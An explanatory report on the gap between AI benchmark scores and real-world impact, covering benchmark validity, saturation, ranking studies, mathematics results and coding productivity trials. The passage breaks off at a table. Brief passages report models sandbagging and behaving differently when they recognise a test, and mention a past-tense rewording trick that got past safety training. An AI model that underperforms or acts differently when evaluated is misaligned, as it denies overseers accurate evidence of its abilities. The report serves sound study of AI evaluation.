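# Why AI capability tests are weak predictors of real-world impact

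## What capability measurements are and what it means for them to predict impact

A capability measurement is any test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. AI developers, universities, government institutes and independent testing groups all run such tests. Most readers value a score mainly as a sign of how much useful work the model will do, or how much harm it could help someone cause. Readers who use a score this way are predicting the model's real-world impact, meaning the changes, good or bad, that its use causes for people, firms or society.

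### Three kinds of test and the decisions that rest on them

Benchmarks, the most familiar kind of capability measurement, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. GSM8K, a widely used example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model earns a point when its short answer exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish between the phenomenon of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for it (the word problems) and the metric (exact match).

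Expert probes are looser tests in which specialists, often called a "red team", question a model to find dangerous knowledge or ways around its safety rules, changing course as they learn how it responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes this flexibility as a key advantage. It also warns that the team's make-up and instructions and the model's tools can all change the result, and that a team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

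Trials with people come closest to actual use. Researchers give some participants an AI model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. The improvement with the model is called uplift. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the model, so researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why randomization matters. If a company's staff adopt AI and also improve, the company may have reorganized at the same time, or its most motivated workers may have adopted AI first. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) puts studies of AI assistance with human subjects in a separate class, called impact evaluations. But a typical trial covers one model version and a narrow task, so applying its result to ordinary life still requires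 a prediction.

Every test result depends on both the model and its setup, meaning the tools, prompts, budget and software around it, which researchers also call a scaffold or harness. Changing the setup can change the result a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A success in a test therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and nobody knows how much more it could do. A capability score also doesn't measure the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose.

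Even so, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the testing organization METR, describes how developers set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or automate AI research. They commit to tighter security and stricter deployment rules for a model whose test results come near a threshold. The European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks in several key provisions, as Carro and colleagues note. Businesses also consult capability tests when they decide which tasks to automate.

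### Voluntary and uncoordinated

Most of this testing is voluntary, and developers choose what to test and what to publish. A few jurisdictions, led by the EU, have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The US government mostly relies on requests, such as a 2026 order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed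 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Developers choose which version of a model to test as well as which scores to publish. They can test it before adding safeguards, to see what it is able to do, or afterwards, to see what it will do for a user. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies report results from only one of these stages.

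The testing is also uncoordinated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Developers who use the same benchmark may still run it in different setups. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to pool results, reports that the common evaluation tools store scores in incompatible formats, and that the same model can give different outputs depending on which provider hosts it. Organizations even define terms differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, the research institute RAND uses "uplift" to mean any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, uses it to mean the improvement of one model version over another.

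Shared outcome data would help more than shared formats. Checking whether scores predict outcomes requires both for the same models, and developers rarely have a reason to collect the outcomes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 documented deployments, concludes that researchers seldom check benchmark scores against the real-world results those scores are supposed to represent.

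### The chain from score to impact

A score measures a model's ability in a test, but the real-world outcome also depends on the model's ability in the field, the user's skill, adoption, safeguards and other bottlenecks. For example, a model's makers might hope that it will stop households from overpaying tax. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions in a tax-law exam could still fail to do this if few households use it.

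The exam question contains every fact the model needs, whereas a real client sends a blurred receipt and forgets to mention a foreign bank account. AI agents, which are models that act through software with little supervision, handle such problems poorly. Bengio and colleagues note that a pop-up advert on a website can derail an agent's entire task. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may also perform significantly better in real settings than in a test, because users may find approaches that the testers never tried.

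The client then has to ask the right question and act on the answer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model did together.

Adoption depends on price, habit and salesmanship as well as a model's ability. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10% when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Differences of that size can easily outweigh a difference in test scores. A model that is right 80% of the time and reaches 40% of households would give correct advice to more than three times as many households as one that is right 90% of the time and reaches 10%.

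Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer uses to limit what users can do with a model. Because they are meant to prevent harmful uses, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weak evidence of harm until someone tests the safeguards too. Bowen and colleagues tested both in OpenAI's GPT-4o and found strong dangerous capabilities and high compliance with harmful requests. Safeguards can also block good uses, as when the tax model refuses to give any advice.

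Some bottlenecks remain no matter how good an AI's answers get. The tax office may take months to process a claim, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions. Bengio and colleagues think it is hard to judge how much material barriers still hold such people back.

Any of these links can break the relation between score and outcome, but in different ways. If missing receipts halve every model's success rate, the scores are too high but the best model is still the best, whereas if they sharply reduce one model's success rate and barely affect another's, the ranking can also be wrong.

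### Level, order and trend

"Benchmarks don't predict impact" can mean that scores overstate success, that scores rank models in the wrong order, or that real-world effects have not risen despite years of rising scores. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Four imaginary models show why that is a mistake. The outcome in this example is the percentage of real jobs that each model completes to the customer's satisfaction.

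| Model | Test score | Outcome if order holds | Outcome if order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 90 | 45 | 35 |

In the case where the order holds, each model's real-world success rate is half its score. The level gap, the difference between a model's score and its success rate, is large, at 30 points for model A and 45 for model D. Yet the rank correlation, a measure from -1 to 1 of how closely two orderings match, is 1. A buyer who picks the top scorer gets the model with the highest success rate, and anyone who knows that success rates are half of scores can predict each one perfectly.

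Where the order fails, the average outcome is the same 37.5%, but the scores are useless for choosing a model. The ranks on the test and in the field differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2 places. The squares of those differences add up to 10, and the standard formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0. A discount repairs a level gap. It does nothing for a correlation of zero. (Four models are also very few: pure chance would put them in exactly the right order one time in 24.)

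Any two things that both rise over time will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Suppose the best score in four successive years is 60, 65, 80 and 90, while the share of firms that pay for AI is 30%, 40%, 45% and 52%. Both rise every year, so their rank correlation is 1. Comparing the yearly changes is a stricter test. Scores rose by 5, 15 and 10 points and adoption by 10, 5 and 7, so the largest gain in scores came with the smallest gain in adoption, and the rank correlation of the changes is -1. Three changes are too few to prove that better models discourage adoption, but they do show that the original correlation came from both series rising over time.

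Comparing different models at the same date removes the drift, but a model from a richer developer may still be better at everything. A benchmark will then correlate with an outcome even if it adds no predictive information beyond a general measure of ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term incremental validity for what a benchmark adds beyond such a measure.

Looking only at the top few models has the opposite effect and lowers a correlation. Suppose scores and outcomes correlate at 0.9 across all models. If the leaders' scores spread only a fifth as widely, and outcomes scatter around the same straight line as much as before, the correlation among the leaders drops to about 0.38. The underlying relation is unchanged, but differences in scores now account for a smaller share of the variation in outcomes.

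Noise in the scores makes this worse and is the reason benchmarks saturate. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has achieved, that it no longer reliably distinguishes them. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error in that gap to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), that approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. They found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

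That count depends on a judgment call. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions. For a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%, their method gives a saturation index of about 0.94, while the full question count would give about 0.13. When they switched to full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of them are saturated.

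### Whether a test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores predict a separate outcome that matters. A test can have either one without the other. An arithmetic exam may measure arithmetic well but predict little about an accountant's work. A test that measures reasoning poorly may still be a good predictor if its scores happen to track general ability.

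One threat to both is contamination, where test items appear in a model's training data and its score partly reflects memory. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, and read this as a likely sign of contamination. A wider problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. This can happen without any leaked test items, because developers who keep whichever training methods raise a popular score will end up with methods that suit that benchmark. Keeping a benchmark private may not help much, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones.

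Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark makers deal with these issues. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, which had agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 50, then cut them to 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

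Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of them readers cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting, which is the closest thing in the review to a check on predictive validity.

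These figures describe what articles reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat inconsistent. On 46 articles that two people read, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The conference papers also leave out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which may influence release decisions. The overall picture still fits later work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, starts from the observation that few if any have been properly tested for whether they measure what they are meant to measure.

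### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues define the evaluation gap as the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The term has official standing because more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on their report. They attribute the gap to three limitations of testing.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to test. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Benchmark results also fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical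 advice, but their benchmark scores were similar. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

The term covers more than one of the claims that the four imaginary models keep separate. Bengio and colleagues describe a level gap when they write that tests often seem to overstate practical utility. The study of warm models is evidence about order, because models with similar scores differed widely in how often they made errors. Tests may instead understate dangerous abilities. In experiments, models have underperformed during evaluations, which is known as sandbagging, and models have become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently in it. The evidence in the report dates from before December 2025, so its figures are for older models than those now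 in use.

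## Studies that test whether benchmark scores predict outside results

Ideally, a study of predictive validity would compare benchmark scores with outcomes such as jobs completed or patients correctly diagnosed. Three studies from 2026 calculate only how well scores predict results on other tests. Failures in these studies are much more informative than successes, because a score that doesn't predict results on a similar test probably won't predict results in a workplace.

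### Commonsense benchmarks and eight related tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four popular benchmarks of commonsense reasoning. One of these, HellaSwag, asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted scores on eight other tasks that should draw on the same knowledge, such as tracking what a character mistakenly believes (False Beliefs), following how objects change over several actions (TRIP) and recognizing sarcasm.

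The correlations varied widely. Rankings on WinoGrande, a benchmark about resolving ambiguous references, correlated at 0.88 with rankings on False Beliefs. The other clearly positive correlations mostly involved False Beliefs, TRIP or, less consistently, sarcasm. Four of the eight tasks had no statistically significant positive correlations. On a task about implied meaning, several correlations were significantly negative, meaning that models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 places if the 23 models were shuffled at random. A buyer who chose a model by its commonsense score would therefore often have done little better than chance.

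Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether commonsense scores add anything to a general measure of ability. They adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests of grammar and academic knowledge. No correlation remained significant, but some estimates were still large, and 23 models are too few to rule out a real effect after so many adjustments.

A second check gave more favourable results. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction formula to five model families, applied it to the sixth, and scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. With size and general scores alone, R² for accuracy was about −0.28 on False Beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48 and 0.45. No version of the formula beat guessing the average for sarcasm or for recognizing a speaker's feelings. The commonsense benchmarks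 therefore add information for some tasks, but the gains are largest on the tasks most like them. In False Beliefs and TRIP, as in the benchmarks, the model must choose the option that fits a described situation.

Some of the weak correlations may be due to noisy outcome measures. The smallest task has only 31 questions, which gives a model's accuracy a standard error of up to nine percentage points. Noise that large hides real relationships. However, better-edited benchmarks did not help. A paraphrased version of WinoGrande had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs.

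### Benchmarks that share a label

Predicting an outcome also requires choosing a benchmark, and a benchmark's label is a poor guide to that choice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is meant to measure. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do.

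Capability benchmarks passed only the first of these tests. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they correlated about as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks. Among safety benchmarks, correlations between those measuring the same concept, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept like bias may have several independent parts, in which case weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. They are still a problem for anyone who uses a single bias score to predict how a model will treat people.

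Desai and colleagues used a regression to explain how strongly each pair of benchmarks agreed. Agreement depended more on whether the two shared a score format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model (coefficient 0.275), than on whether they tested the same concept (0.138).

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases, but its scores can mislead. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (by 0.15 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning. The study measures no outcomes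 outside the benchmarks, so it bears on construct validity and only indirectly on impact.

### Ranking agents by whether their position holds

Leaderboard organizers can test whether scores predict other results by holding some tasks back. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI agents this way, drawing on a 149-team industrial maintenance competition in which teams saw their results on a public leaderboard before a hidden evaluation. For 20 entries in the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69. Hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average, but the order of entries seems fairly well preserved. For 13 entries in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues rightly call this result only suggestive.

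They propose three checks of increasing difficulty:

- Hold out a random part of the tasks.
- Rank agents on five of six groups of tasks, such as those about chillers or hydraulic pumps, and test them on the sixth.
- Reword the tasks without changing their meaning.

Changes like these can greatly affect success rates. In one maintenance benchmark that Patel and colleagues cite, the success rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. Vague phrasing of the kind operators use reduced the success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%.

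An agent's final score would be α × (average result) − β × (instability of its rank) − γ × (unevenness across tasks). Patel and colleagues have not yet set the three weights or run the study to test the formula. Their bar for success also seems too low. Their view that ordinary leaderboards mislead requires, among other things, a correlation below 0.85 in at least two of the three checks, yet a leaderboard with a correlation of 0.8 would be very useful to a buyer. They acknowledge having no data that links any ranking to what happens in a plant, such as how often operators override the agent.

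### When rankings deserve trust

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings can be trustworthy even when scores are not. His main example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove much of the field's progress in the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other image collections, but the order of models largely does. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection they had built from noisy web data, the ranking stayed the same.

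Those models all learned from the same training set. But language models learn from huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model's training data may include far more material resembling the test than another's. Hardt compares this to students who prepare unequally for an exam, and he proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing it.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models, with and without briefly training each model on a benchmark's own practice material before testing it. With the training, two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

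Another result makes it less likely that the extra training created this agreement artificially. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the ranking on this measure before the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (0.78). For instruction-trained models, the agreement was only 0.51.

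This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but weaker evidence about impact. The method identifies the models with the most potential after further training, which helps a company that plans to train a model for its own use but is little help in judging a chatbot that people use without training it. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and some commercial developers do not easily allow the extra training. Hardt also warns that a ranking averaged over many tasks is fragile, since adding weak models to a popular leaderboard can change the order at the top.

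### One general factor

The strongest argument that benchmarks are informative is that models that rank high on one tend to rank high on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If most scores reflect one general ability, any decent benchmark gives a rough idea of how a model will do on other tasks, including work that nobody has turned into a test.

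The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses models tested on several of the benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. The index can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions, however, that part of the agreement comes from time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations for benchmarks with sparse data over long periods. The cause of the remaining agreement is unclear. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. There may be an underlying ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or developers may work on many domains separately and improve them all before each release. The difference matters a lot for prediction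 because an underlying ability should help with tasks that no developer has thought about, while separate work on each domain would not.

IQ has a record of predicting academic achievement and job performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no comparable record yet, and Epoch AI describes a link to revenue only as a hope. A single scale also doesn't work for people and models together. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people get nearly everything right on certain abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

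### A score without a natural unit

Even if the general factor is real, its size is hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on this problem, gives the index's formula as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is three units more capable than one that scores 27%, and a model that scores 50% is one unit more capable than the one at 27%. Those distances come from the choice of curve. Other curves can fit the data just as well, and they would keep the order of the models but change the gaps.

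The essay makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but neither measures how much more useful the newer model is.

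This objection does not affect rank correlations, which depend only on order. But it does mean that a ten-point gain can't be read as a particular amount of extra benefit or harm. Estimating that amount requires comparing scores with an outcome that has its own unit, such as money or hours saved. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends looking directly at usage and economic data, but acknowledges that they arrive later and are harder to collect.

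### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of high scores preceding real results. Scores on several maths benchmarks began to rise faster in about 2024, although the essay on the missing y-axis suggests that newer tests may explain part of the change. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim by Paul Erdős about points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

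These results show that scores and achievements rose in the same period, but not whether the models with the best scores solved the most problems. That would be hard to check because some of the solvers are internal models.

In mathematics, unusually few steps separate a benchmark score from a real-world result, because people can check the answers. An open problem, like a test question, usually comes with a precise statement, so the model doesn't depend on a client to supply missing details. Mathematicians can verify a proof without trusting whoever produced it, and for some proofs a program called a proof checker does most of the checking. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample, which came from an AI model, was extremely quick to verify. A correct proof counts as a result even if nobody else adopts the model.

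Checking proofs also makes unreliable models useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof, which a checker can identify. A customer-service agent with the same success rate would be useless, because every failure reaches a customer. In mathematics, an average score can therefore understate what a model will achieve, whereas the usual complaint is that benchmarks overstate it.

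Some benchmarks now use tasks whose solutions are themselves real results. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which its developers discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, consists of unsolved research problems, so a model that solves one has produced new mathematics. But effects beyond mathematics still depend on slower steps. For example, before a new optimization algorithm can improve an airline's schedules, someone has to show that it beats the software the airline already uses.

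## Coding: tests passed, code accepted and software released

As in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work in software, often by running the code for a few seconds. But before correct code affects anyone, a project has to accept it, someone has to release it and people have to use it. Researchers have now measured outcomes at each of these stages, so coding offers unusually good evidence of how well test scores predict real-world impact.

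### How SWE-bench Verified grades a code change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, known as issues, from 12 open-source projects. Human developers had already resolved all of them. A model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue.

The grader then applies the change and runs unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as expected. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the model has solved the problem. Others already pass and should still pass if the model has broken nothing. The model earns a point only if every test passes.

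"Verified" means that people screened the tasks to remove tests that would reject valid fixes. It is harder to remove the opposite error, where tests accept bad fixes. Unit tests don't check whether code is readable or follows the project's conventions, and they miss any damage in places that no test covers. A score of 60% therefore means that a model's code passed the tests for 60% of the issues. The share resolved to the maintainers' satisfaction may be quite different.

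### What maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR measured that difference. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated grader. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They said whether they would accept it and, if not, gave their main reason.

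Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

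After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before it. The two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the automated grader, while the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

The adjustment is based on a small sample of 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap in level is large at either end of the range.

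Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or failure to follow the project's standards. Other changes broke code elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the original problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model in ways the test scores don't show. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing changes from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three had nearly equal test results, but GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Five models are too few for a useful rank correlation, and METR says it isn't claiming that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

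METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. It also favoured the models in one way, because METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests that they would normally demand. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

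METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Whether developers finish sooner

Acceptance rates don't measure whether AI saves developers time. A change that a maintainer would reject may still save a developer an hour if it needs only small repairs, and an acceptable change may take an hour to check. Measuring the effect on time requires comparing how long people take to do similar work with and without AI.

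Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this in a randomized trial for METR, with tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

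S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time a task took.

Developers in METR's trial expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. METR notes that the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

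Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size and complexity of those projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The result shows that models with good benchmark scores can still slow developers down in a demanding setting, but Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to other settings or later models.

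METR began a larger repeat in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also reduced pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

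Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 35%. If the developer submits only the first half to a trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

One developer also completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. In the raw results, tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Such studies will probably get harder to run as models improve, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI.

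In a newer study design, every participant uses AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This suggests that the newer model is more useful to people, at least for this task. But the pilot covers only two models and a single task with an easily measured result, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

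Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is that large. An obvious one is that developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all.

### A company that doubled its output

Experiments on single tasks also don't measure what happens when a whole company uses AI for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the shared code per month.

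The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they kept using it. Another part of the company's increase came in early 2026, when output rose among all developers at once, and the data aren't enough to tell whether AI caused it. AI could therefore have multiplied output by anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

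Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reviewers regarded the last two as large advances in coding. If better scores quickly made people more productive, AI users should have pulled further ahead of non-users after each release. He et al. found no significant sign of this. The result isn't strong evidence that better models made no difference, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release and the method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone in the same month.

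The age of the code seems to have mattered more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories (code collections) created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the real cause. Either way, a company can't use a single score per model to predict which of its repositories will benefit.

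A target based on counting pull requests invites people to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the extra output put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by automating reviews:

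| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
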